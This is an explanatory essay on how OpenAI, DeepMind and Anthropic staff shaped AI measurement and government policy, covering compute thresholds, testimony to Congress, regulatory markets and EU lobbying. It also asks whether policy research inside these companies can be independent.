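Compute was the easiest thing to count. The AI Index, based at Stanford University, tries to cover much more, including research papers, test scores, investment and jobs. Clark served on its steering committee while he ran policy at OpenAI. He co-wrote its 2021 report with Deep Ganguli, Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, and James Manyika, one of DeepMind's ethics fellows, among others.

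In October 2019 the AI Index brought more than 150 specialists to Stanford to discuss what was wrong with existing measurements. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, grouped their concerns into six questions:

- What counts as AI?
- What contributes to technical progress?
- How can records of publications show who is doing which research?
- How does AI affect the economy, especially jobs?
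- How does it affect society, including human rights and development?
- How can anyone measure the risks of systems already in use?

The answer to the first question affects the answers to all the others. The number of AI companies, for example, depends heavily on whether the count includes firms that use AI or only those that make it. Even the technical figures were less reliable than they looked. Researchers who compete on one set of test questions may build systems that do well on that set without being better at the task. They also abandon a test once it becomes easy, which makes long-term progress hard to track. One participant said that many medical methods with promising published results had not spread in healthcare because they did not fit real working conditions.

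Susan Athey, a Stanford economist, described a general policy problem. Governments have to make decisions before they can observe the outcomes they care about, such as what people earn years after a training course. They need early measures that predict those outcomes, and a badly chosen measure can reward people for making the outcomes worse. Nobody at the time knew how well training compute or a test score predicted AI's effects on society.

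Google, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, another developer of language models, were among the Index's sponsors, and Clark listed both the AI Index and OpenAI as his affiliations on the paper. These connections gave the Index access to people who understood the technology, but also meant that companies helped pay for the public's main yearly account of their own industry.

### A monitoring plan for governments

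By 2021 Clark was at Anthropic. He and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge proposed that governments measure AI progress themselves. They defined measurement as collecting information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating a measurement over time.

| What governments would follow | Example | What they could do with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from systems in use | Test whether commercial face-recognition software works equally well for everyone | Check that companies obey the law, and rank their products |
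| Progress in research | Compare the number of papers on a subject with the improvement in test scores | Fund neglected or difficult areas |
| The resources behind progress | Estimate who is using the most compute | Get early warning of powerful new systems |
| Readiness for a particular field | Review AI for medical diagnosis | Release useful health data or hold a competition |

Whittlestone and Clark used face recognition as their main example. In 2018 two academics tested products from several companies and found that performance varied by gender and skin type. IBM updated its software in response. The next year NIST tested more than 100 systems and published 1,200 pages of technical analysis. But these studies were occasional, and companies change their software all the time. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test such products continuously, so they would soon detect when an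 update made a product worse.

Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should choose the questions and keep the main databases, but could pay universities or companies for some of the technical work. They predicted that if governments left the work to others, the private sector would fund measurements that served "narrow commercial interests". They did not say what the plan would cost. The cheapest version would give extra money to teams already doing similar work, and the most ambitious would create a new government department. They recommended starting with small pilot projects and planned to talk to policymakers before giving more detail.

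The researchers dealt with possible objections mostly in passing. They wrote that expert panels can still be useful for new or fast-changing subjects, but that officials may not know when to call one without constant monitoring. Governments could protect privacy by testing products on existing datasets instead of collecting new personal data. The researchers also recognised that a measurement office might produce reports that nobody in government used, so each pilot should answer a question a particular department had asked.

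To address worries about trade secrets, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments see only what an ordinary customer could see, apart from some confidential exchanges with companies about security threats. This weakened their plan, because governments could test a product on sale but not a model that its developer kept private, as Anthropic did at first with Claude. They also hoped that monitoring compute would show officials who was about to deploy a powerful system, but estimates of compute relied on what developers chose to publish, so a company could avoid notice by not disclosing its compute.

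Public rankings could also encourage the narrow competition that Mishra and colleagues had described a year earlier. Companies might improve their scores on a government's test without improving their products. A government could reduce this problem by changing its test data regularly or keeping some of it secret. That would cost more and require the permanent technical staff that Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to hire.

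### What the labs' figures left out

OpenAI's studies counted only the final training run of successful models. They left out failed attempts, earlier experiments, and the computing power companies used to run their products, which OpenAI believed already exceeded the amount used for training. Sevilla and colleagues noted that companies might also have large models they had never disclosed.

A chart of the largest systems also leaves out important ideas that needed little compute. OpenAI acknowledged this by listing several in an appendix. Among them was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. The transformer took slightly less compute than VGG, an image-recognition model from 2014. A government that followed only the projects using the most compute would have missed the most important language research of the period.

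The labs could have reported other things that outsiders couldn't estimate, such as how much they spent on safety, how often their systems failed in use, or what customers did with them. These figures could have embarrassed a company or helped its competitors. Figures on compute mostly showed that the field was advancing quickly, and OpenAI's proposed response, more public money for academic computing, required nothing of the company itself. Outsiders later confirmed the main result, but the choice of what to measure still affected which problems policymakers heard about.

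### Compute thresholds

Laws now use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a requirement that ended when President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Illinois's audit law also uses 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) reported that the compute used to train leading systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and that governments were increasingly using access to compute as a means of control.

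Some people worked on both the measurements and the case for using them in policy. Girish Sastry, who led OpenAI's addendum to its 2018 study, was a primary author of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024). Lennart Heim had worked on the 2022 study of compute trends, and Haydn Belfield on the 2020 report about verifying developers' claims, which suggested measuring compute as a way to check them. This overlap shows that the research continued, but not that any legislator chose a threshold because of it. Compute is also an obvious choice for a law because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas some abilities appear abruptly and nobody can test for them until a model exists.

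The early studies help explain why a fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. First, more models exceed it as compute grows. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, in February 2025. On current trends, there will be about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Second, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If language models improved only as fast as image recognition did between 2012 and 2019, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model seven years later with about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, well below any of these thresholds. CNAS (2024) likewise expected dangerous capabilities to spread quickly once the leading companies had them.

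Legislators can raise a compute threshold or combine it with a minimum revenue, as Illinois did. That exempts small firms, including any with a dangerous model. CSET, citing its survey of more than 400 AI researchers, questions whether policymakers should focus so much on compute. Compute seems most useful for deciding whose models to test first.

Several governments have since set up bodies to run such tests. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States placed its own within NIST, whose work on face recognition Whittlestone and Clark had praised. Both institutes resemble the more ambitious version of their plan, though many others had asked for something similar. Developers have also let the institutes test models before release, which goes beyond the customer access Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. Governments still lack much of the information they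 would need. *The Closing Window* (2026) asks them to make developers report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and to protect employees who reveal dangers.

Developers still produce some of the most important numbers. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic decided what counted as leading, supplied the records and used its own models to rate them, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation without access to its internal work. Sevilla and colleagues could check OpenAI's 2018 estimates because other developers had published enough about their hardware and training.

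## What did the labs ask of governments?

Better measurement was also OpenAI and Anthropic's most consistent request in Washington. Their staff asked for public money and more measurement of AI in each of four written statements to Congress between 2018 and 2022. Only one of the four asked for computing power for academics, and none asked for binding rules on AI developers.

| Statement | Funding | Measurement and standards | Computing for academics | Binding rules |
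|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark for OpenAI, April 2018 | Doctoral places, university start-ups, retraining, competitions | A lead agency for measuring AI | No | No |
| Brockman for OpenAI, June 2018 | More resources for measuring progress | Government measurement that countries could harmonise | No | No |
| Clark for OpenAI, June 2019 | Research on detecting fakes, public education | Shared tests for synthetic media | No | Not yet |
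| Clark for Anthropic, September 2022 | Full funding of the CHIPS and Science Act | More tests from NIST, and monitoring of AI at home and abroad | A national research resource | No |

Witnesses tend to ask a committee for what it can provide, and a science committee can fund research more easily than it can regulate products. This only partly explains what the labs asked for, because the Senate committee that heard Clark in 2022 also deals with consumer protection.

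### Testimony to Congress

Greg Brockman told two House science subcommittees that AGI might arrive sooner than people commonly expected (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). He recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution", and more work on how fast the field was moving and what might slow it down. He also wanted governments to lay the foundations for international coordination, because a military race would pressure countries to use AGI before checking that it was safe. He suggested starting with measurement. If each government had a team measuring AI, the teams would want to agree on methods, which would give officials in different countries a reason to talk.

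However, agreeing on methods does not make rivals less competitive, and measurements can intensify a rivalry. Clark later used figures on Chinese AI to argue for more American investment.

Brockman also told the subcommittees that if AGI produced enormous profits, the returns beyond some point should not belong only to a small group. He did not ask Congress to limit returns, though OpenAI limited those of its own first investors nine months later.

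Clark had complained in April 2018 that nobody could tell how fast self-driving cars were improving, because their makers treated performance figures as proprietary. He asked the government to fund more measurement and hold more public competitions, rather than to require companies by law to disclose these figures. He also argued for doctoral fellowships, partly by citing figures from the University of California, Berkeley, where applications for doctorates in AI had risen from 474 in 2011 to 2,229 in 2018, while the number of students admitted had risen only from 13 to 46. More fellowships would help universities, which were losing researchers to companies, and would also give the companies more people to hire.

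At the 2019 hearing on deepfakes, Clark warned the House Intelligence Committee that the problem would get worse. While preparing, OpenAI's staff had easily found free tools for making fake media, some of which ran in a web browser. Clark thought it would be hard to restrict the technology without also restricting useful research, since similar methods help to analyse health data and design bridges. Some of the best defences might not involve AI. For example, a cloned voice would be less useful to criminals who could not disguise their phone numbers.

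He suggested that social networks label material whose origin they could not establish, and that editing software keep a log of changes to an image. He wanted the government to provide steady funding for detection research, standard ways to measure how convincing fakes had become, and courses to introduce the public to AI. He suspected that large-scale regulation would eventually be necessary, but argued that officials first needed to understand what they were regulating.

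This order of work was reasonable in 2019, when Clark could not say how good either the fakes or the detectors were. It also left most of the immediate effort to governments and social networks. OpenAI was then partway through its release of GPT-2, and Clark offered staged release as a model for other developers to adopt voluntarily. He had also asked the AI community for suggestions, and a common theme in the 25 replies was that regulating basic AI research would be unproductive. That is unsurprising if many of the replies came from AI researchers.

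### Computing power and China

In September 2022 Clark, by then at Anthropic, asked senators to support the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public computing service for academics, few of whom could afford to train a leading model. He wanted academics to work close enough to the frontier to check the companies' systems, though he did not expect them to overtake the companies.

He also argued that the government should pay for this even though many companies were already developing AI, because universities could try ideas that were not ready for industry and work on problems that companies neglected. They could also test systems under local conditions. An algorithm that works well at one hospital may do badly at another with different scanners and patients, so Clark wanted universities to work with nearby hospitals to adapt and test such tools.

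Much of the testimony was about China. Huawei had described a model similar to GPT-3 eleven months after OpenAI published its paper, and a group linked to Tsinghua University had since released what Clark considered the best open language model. Chinese teams had also written 58% of the leading papers on re-identification, the task of recognising the same person in footage from different security cameras. These examples are good evidence that China had capable researchers, but a weaker argument for a computing service for American academics, because China could catch up with American companies whether or not universities could examine the companies' models.

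Clark added that a public service would force people to decide openly who could run very large experiments and how to test the results. Companies were making those decisions in private. He hoped the experience would help the government find "smart, lightweight regulations", but did not propose any.

His conclusion appealed to senators for money to test AI systems. In a footnote, he disclosed that one of Anthropic's models, which the public could not yet use, had written most of it.

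The government later launched a pilot of the research resource. Clark told Congress that Anthropic was one of the pilot's 25 non-governmental partners and had endorsed a bill called the CREATE AI Act. In that testimony, he described federal funding as a way to widen access to generative models as well as to computing power and data. Anthropic sold access to such models, so it now had a commercial interest in the subject alongside its interest in safety research.

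### DeepMind and the National Health Service

The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017. The committee's *Call for evidence* (2017) set a deadline of 6 September and limited submissions to six pages. In July, just after the inquiry began, the data protection regulator ruled on the Royal Free hospital trust's sharing of patients' records with DeepMind.

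The committee's report, *AI in the UK*, quotes DeepMind in its chapter on healthcare. DeepMind agreed that the National Health Service (NHS) should receive something in return for giving companies data to develop AI, but said there were "many ways to recognise and return value". DeepMind had given the Royal Free five years' free use of the Streams app in return for testing it. Doteveryone, a think tank, told the committee that the case showed public bodies giving away valuable data for nothing and lacking the skill to negotiate with technology companies.

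Neither side could easily prove what the data was worth. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and AI researcher, noted that IBM had paid $1 billion for an American company with five to six million patients' records, or $167 to $200 per patient. At that price, the Royal Free's 1.6 million records would have been worth roughly $270 million to $320 million. But IBM had bought a whole business, whereas DeepMind had used the records to test a single app. The comparison still shows why the form of payment mattered. Free software has a known cost to its supplier, while a share of future profits could be worth far more or nothing.

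DeepMind also told the committee that the NHS could not set aside the resources to fully explore what AI could do. Health economists at the University of York pointed out that money for AI would be hard to take from front-line services, and wanted the government to decide whether the spending was worthwhile. DeepMind had a stake in that decision because the NHS was a potential customer.

According to *Will the UK regulate AI?*, the Lords considered "blanket AI-specific regulation" inappropriate at that stage and preferred to rely on each industry's existing regulators. DeepMind's comments on the NHS do not show that the company influenced this conclusion.

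### Advisory posts

Some of the labs' staff also advised governments directly. In his 2022 testimony, Clark listed himself as co-founder of Anthropic, co-chair of the AI Index, and member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The committee's vice-chair was James Manyika, the former DeepMind ethics fellow, by then at Google. Clark also co-chaired a group of experts on classifying AI systems at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

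OpenAI contributed to a study of AI that Congress's auditors published in March 2018. In Britain, Clark and his Anthropic colleague Jared Mueller helped write *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022), which was evidence for a government review of the country's computing needs. Their co-authors included people from a London think tank and from Cambridge, two of whom had already worked with lab staff on other papers.

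Governments needed this help because few officials had worked on large models. The drawback was that the same people could advise on a policy, supply the figures for it and work for a company it affected. Clark disclosed his positions, so senators could take them into account. Still, several of the figures he gave them came from the AI Index, and one of his examples came from an Anthropic paper.

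Clark also commented at the hearing on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, then in development, which is voluntary guidance on how organisations can identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. He wanted NIST to connect the framework to specific tests, and said that Anthropic used nearly every outside test it could find. His suggestion would have made it easier to check whether companies followed the guidance, but they could still have ignored it.

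### A market for regulators

Clark had already helped to write a more ambitious plan. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), he and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments leave much of the detailed regulation of AI to competing private organisations. They thought technical expertise was concentrated in companies, and that legislators could not rewrite detailed rules as fast as the technology changed. The system would work in four steps:

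1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve this outcome.
3. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

Clark and Hadfield applied the idea to commercial drones, which an attacker might confuse by altering what their cameras see. A government might set a limit on crashes caused by such attacks. One private regulator might then require developers to test every new model against thousands of altered images. A competitor might prove mathematically that small changes to an image cannot affect the drone's course. If the second method achieved the same safety for less money, developers would switch to it, and the government would not need to know in advance which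 method was better.

England and Wales already regulate lawyers in a similar way. Several professional bodies regulate different kinds of lawyer, and a public board supervises the regulators. But most lawyers cannot freely choose their regulator, so this is better evidence that a government can supervise private regulators than that competition between regulators works.

The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. In a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated those securities, and many with excellent ratings later failed.

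The licence was Clark and Hadfield's main safeguard. A developer might prefer a lenient regulator, but that regulator would lose its whole business if the government found that its clients were missing the target. This threat works only if the government is likely enough to find out. Suppose leniency brings a regulator an extra $5 million a year, and its licence is worth $50 million in future profits. The regulator would lose money on average by being lenient only if its chance of losing the licence were above 10% a year. That is achievable for drones, because crashes happen often enough to count. If leniency could be proved only by a disaster that happened about once in 50 years, the chance would be 2% a year, and the licence would have to be worth more than $250 million to deter it.

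A regulatory market is therefore better suited to frequent, visible harms than to the rare catastrophes that most concerned many people at the labs. For catastrophes, the government would have to examine how the private regulators worked instead of waiting for results, and it would need much of the expertise the plan was supposed to make unnecessary. The monitoring scheme Clark and Whittlestone proposed in 2021 would have supplied some of that expertise.

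*Regulatory Markets* (2023), a longer version of the plan, adds that political debate concentrates on a few prominent dangers, such as biased algorithms, while AI may also disrupt existing rules that keep banks stable, markets competitive and medicines safe. Lawyers and compliance staff in those industries may see the problem before legislators do, and private regulators would have a commercial reason to use that knowledge. These regulators would have less reason to look for problems that no client wanted to pay to solve.

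The idea returned in California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Under that version of the bill, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could choose whether to seek certification. Those that did would get some protection against lawsuits if a certified model injured somebody. Clark and Hadfield had wanted to require developers to buy regulation, whereas the bill rewarded them for choosing it. Developers would probably prefer this, but it makes a lenient certifier more dangerous, because the certifier's clients would get legal protection as well as an easy test, and injured people could find it harder to win compensation.

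### OpenAI and the European AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding law that would set strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. During 2022, EU legislators considered extending some of these duties to general-purpose systems like GPT-3, because customers could use them for high-risk work.

OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act in September 2022. It did not publish the paper, but TIME obtained it through a freedom of information request and reported on it in June 2023. OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but accepted that people could put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought the Act's separate requirement to label such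 material would be enough.

There was a reasonable case for regulating uses instead of models. The same model can write a poem or reject a job application, and OpenAI already reviewed the products that customers built on GPT-3. But under such rules, a small company that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have been responsible for a model whose training data it had never seen. If that data made the tool biased, only OpenAI could have corrected the cause.

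The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives general-purpose models separate rules rather than treating them as high-risk by default. Developers generally have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI avoided the category it had objected to, but it still has binding duties. It is hard to say how much its paper influenced the outcome, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed the debate.

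OpenAI told TIME that European policymakers had requested the paper, that it drew on the company's experience with systems like GPT-3, and that the EU's AI Act had changed substantially since then. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, the digital rights group that had left the Partnership on AI, told the magazine that OpenAI was in effect asking officials to trust it to regulate itself.

A month before the article appeared, Altman had asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. His request does not strictly contradict the European paper, because a company can want licences for much more powerful systems and lighter rules for GPT-3. But the public heard a general request for regulation, while officials in Brussels received specific objections to a nearly finished law. That May, Altman also told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply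 with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

Anthropic's public requests changed in the same period. In July 2023, ten months after Clark's testimony on research funding, Amodei testified at a Senate hearing on principles for regulating AI (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that he urged senators to pass legislation and warned that AI might soon make biological weapons easier to produce. He also wanted the government to secure the supply chain, from chips to finished models. Anthropic had a reason to ask for laws because models had become more capable, and senators were by then inviting such requests.

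### Lobbying budgets

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 to lobby the US federal government in 2023, the first year for which it disclosed a total, and $1.76 million in 2024, according to MIT Technology Review. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. In 2025 each company disclosed about $3 million, more than ten times its 2023 figure. Google, which owned DeepMind, had already spent over $20 million on lobbying in 2018, across all the subjects that concerned it.

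These figures make the labs' efforts to influence policy look more sudden than they were. American law does not count testimony to a congressional committee as lobbying, and employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying need not register. The federal lobbying register also does not cover papers sent to officials in Brussels. Most of the labs' efforts before 2023 would therefore not appear in it.

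Lobbying disclosures also leave out election spending, which has become much larger. Brockman, who asked Congress for better measurement in 2018, was among the first backers of Leading the Future. This political group began in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes separate AI laws in each state. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation.

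## Could policy research inside a company be independent?

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic paid the people who studied how to govern them. An employer can influence such research without asking anyone to falsify a result, because it decides which questions staff have time for, reviews their drafts, controls the models they study, sets their pay, and chooses which findings to repeat in public. The most detailed evidence comes from Google's research division, a sister organisation of DeepMind, and from OpenAI after 2022, while outsiders know very little about Anthropic.

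### Choosing the questions

A company that never blocks a paper can still avoid bad news by giving its researchers other subjects. The clearest example from the three labs is OpenAI's economics team in 2025. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* summarises a Wired report, based on four sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. According to the report, at least two members of the team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who wrote in a parting message that the team was moving away from real research and becoming the company's propaganda arm.

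OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work on both benefits and disruptions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. But shortly after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. The memo is better evidence than the anonymous complaints because it contains the company's own reasoning. Researchers who have to offer a solution with every problem will tend to choose problems the company can solve.

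None of this shows how OpenAI chose its policy questions before 2023. The only signs from those years are indirect, such as its detailed studies of computing power and the few figures it released on how customers used GPT-3.

### Review before publication

In 2020 Google began to require its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on "sensitive topics". These included bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, and systems that recommend content. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) described changes to three papers during company reviews:

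- A manager told researchers studying recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The published version mentioned accuracy, fairness and diversity instead, and it no longer named Google's products or credited its researchers.
- A paper on translation softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.
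- Researchers who had found that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text removed their discussion of the legal risks. The review took more than 100 emails.

The last of these was probably the study of text memorised by GPT-2 that DeepMind's researchers later used in their classification of harms. If so, the review left the technical finding in, but readers did not learn how it might affect a company in court.

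Timnit Gebru's exit that December drew far more attention. She and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person AI ethics team at Google. Gebru said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, a senior vice-president, complained that the paper dwelled on harms and ignored work to reduce them. A peer reviewer might reasonably make the same criticism but would normally ask for a revision, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics process.

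Both cases happened at Google Research, so they are not evidence about DeepMind's practice at the time. They still affected much of the field. According to Quartz's *The dangers of letting Google lead AI research*, Google and DeepMind together produced twice as much research at leading AI conferences as any other company or university. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind itself had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was especially reluctant to publish results that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look worse than theirs.

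The best evidence about OpenAI comes from Miles Brundage, who left in October 2024 after more than six years to work with fewer constraints, as Fortune (2024) reported. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped write OpenAI's, but he thought they had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and was sure that his attempts to be impartial about OpenAI had not entirely succeeded.

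Brundage is credible partly because he was not hostile to OpenAI; he praised his managers and advised most people who could work there to do so. However, he did not identify any paper that OpenAI had blocked or changed. He also linked the problem to the company's growing prominence, which suggests that review was lighter when his team wrote its main papers. According to Business Insider, he mentioned on X a feeling among colleagues that "speaking up has big costs".

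OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also objected to research by someone who was not on the staff. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board and worked at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a paper on how governments and companies signal their intentions. It contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which had pushed competitors to hurry. According to The New York Times, Altman told her the paper could harm OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic analysis.

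The board dismissed Altman that November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. The paper was one part of a larger conflict, so it is not clear that she lost her seat because of it. Directors also have duties to their organisation that other academics do not. But OpenAI stated in its Charter that its main duty was to humanity, which makes it harder to argue that a director should have kept such criticism private.

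### Control of models and information

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that companies can shape AI research even when they don't employ the researchers. In her view, the advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies controlled, so universities that wanted to study modern AI depended on those companies. She compares this with the Cold War, when the American military influenced what academics studied and punished some who dissented.

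GPT-3 fits Meredith Whittaker's argument well, because outsiders could study only what was accessible through OpenAI's API. But she probably understates the importance of new ideas, such as the transformer. The open models of 2022 also gave academics an alternative, although companies had built some of them or supplied the hardware.

Whittaker also warns that companies promote mild forms of criticism. In an extract that the sociologist Antonio Casilli circulated, she gives "AI bias bounties" as an example, because they treat discrimination as a fault in the code and let engineers decide what counts as bias. Brundage and dozens of co-authors had proposed such bounties the year before. Her objection applies to the bounties but less to their report as a whole, since they also recommended outside audits and considered regulation necessary.

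Companies also decide who may discuss their unreleased systems. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of leaking details of its models' design to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three had warned colleagues that new designs might make AI systems harder to understand and control. They said OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had allegedly mishandled.

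OpenAI denied that it had fired three safety researchers for raising concerns and said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). In an open letter, the researchers replied that they had spoken to outsiders in coordination with board members and executives. They feared that former colleagues were now afraid to speak (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the evidence from the investigation. The three researchers did technical work, but policy researchers also depend on this kind of contact with outside experts.

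### Pay and shares

High pay attracts researchers from universities and makes leaving a company expensive. DeepMind spent nearly £400 million on staff and related costs in 2018, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. This figure covers the whole company and is not evidence that anyone changed a conclusion for money.

Karen Hao interviewed nearly three dozen people for a 2020 profile of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review. She found that OpenAI expected employees to absorb the company's Charter at one level of the career ladder and to hold colleagues to it at a higher one. This could have encouraged criticism, since OpenAI promised in the Charter to put safety before competition, but managers decided whether an employee had met the standard. Many of the people Hao interviewed would speak only anonymously.

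The strongest evidence is a May 2024 Vox report that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, refused to sign. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company dropped the condition. The threat alone could have kept people quiet, so former employees' silence is weak evidence that they had no complaints.

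Departures also change the views of those who remain. Nolan cites Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that it was hard to make sure the organisation's values guided its actions. His complaint is about the company's general conduct and is not evidence of how it reviews papers.

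### Selective use of results

A company can publish research freely and still use it selectively. Hao described an internal plan in which OpenAI wrote that it needed the trust of AI researchers to influence governments, and should treat those researchers as an audience for its communications. Policy papers could help build that trust whether or not OpenAI followed their advice. OpenAI also did not publish some of what it told governments, including its paper to European officials on the AI Act.

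A company can also reinterpret its research years later. In 2025, OpenAI reinterpreted its staged release of GPT-2, and Brundage publicly disputed the new account. He said that if he still worked there, he would be asking why the company had written it that way. Employees can ask such a question internally, but readers learned of this one because he had left.

### Studies of industry funding

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) tried to measure corporate influence across the field and compared technology companies with the tobacco industry. American tobacco companies set up a research council in 1954, and by 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the work was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that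 acknowledged smoking was dangerous. This let the industry distort science without publishing a false result. The Abdallas saw a parallel in Google's boast of more than 200 papers on responsible AI in one year.

They then checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 large technology companies, including Google and OpenAI.

| Professors with known ties or none | Direct funding | Any tie, including past jobs and student funding |
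|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Professors who had written about ethics were as likely to have direct funding as AI professors in general, so companies did not seem to favour ethics researchers. The Abdallas could not determine the funding of 16 ethics authors, so the true share of ethics authors with direct funding could be anywhere between 39% and 71%. The 97% figure counts even an old internship as a tie.

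Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from two machine-learning conferences. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that the share with corporate ties, through authors or funding, rose from 43% in 2008 and 2009 to 79% in 2018 and 2019. It puts the share with a corporate author at 71% in the later years, but the final version of the study lowered this to 55%. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2022) quotes Birhane and her colleagues suggesting that the field's emphasis on performance and efficiency helps large companies achieve their aims and may suppress other values.

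Only two of the 100 papers mentioned that the work could do harm. Corporate money cannot fully explain this, because more than half of the papers from 2008 and 2009 had no corporate ties, and nearly all of those did not mention harm either.

A much larger study, Hagendorff and Meding's *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), searched 10,772 conference papers from 2015 to 2019 for words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "security". The shares of industry and academic papers that used them differed by only about three percentage points. However, searching for words cannot distinguish a paper that criticises a company's use of personal data from one that advertises a more private product.

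None of these studies can prove that money changed anyone's conclusions. Companies may fund researchers who already share their outlook, and may hire those whose work is already popular. The Abdallas said they could not show that technology companies intended to influence academics, since the tobacco companies' intentions came out only through lawsuits. The studies offer even less evidence about policy teams inside the labs, where every researcher had a corporate tie. To measure the effect there, someone would have to compare drafts with published papers, as Reuters did in a few cases at Google.

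### The case for working inside

Employees could study models that nobody else had. OpenAI's staff examined GPT-2's biases before its release, and Anthropic's red-teaming study needed assistants that the researchers could retrain. Employees could also act on what they learned. Brundage says his teams started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and led work on its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and how it was tested. He also advised executives and the board directly, which an outside critic can rarely do.

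Insiders can also get technical knowledge earlier. Brundage wrote that people at the leading companies had increasingly realised that a model performs better if it uses more computing power while answering, but that public research had only begun to consider what this meant for policy. A rule based only on training compute would not account for this improvement.

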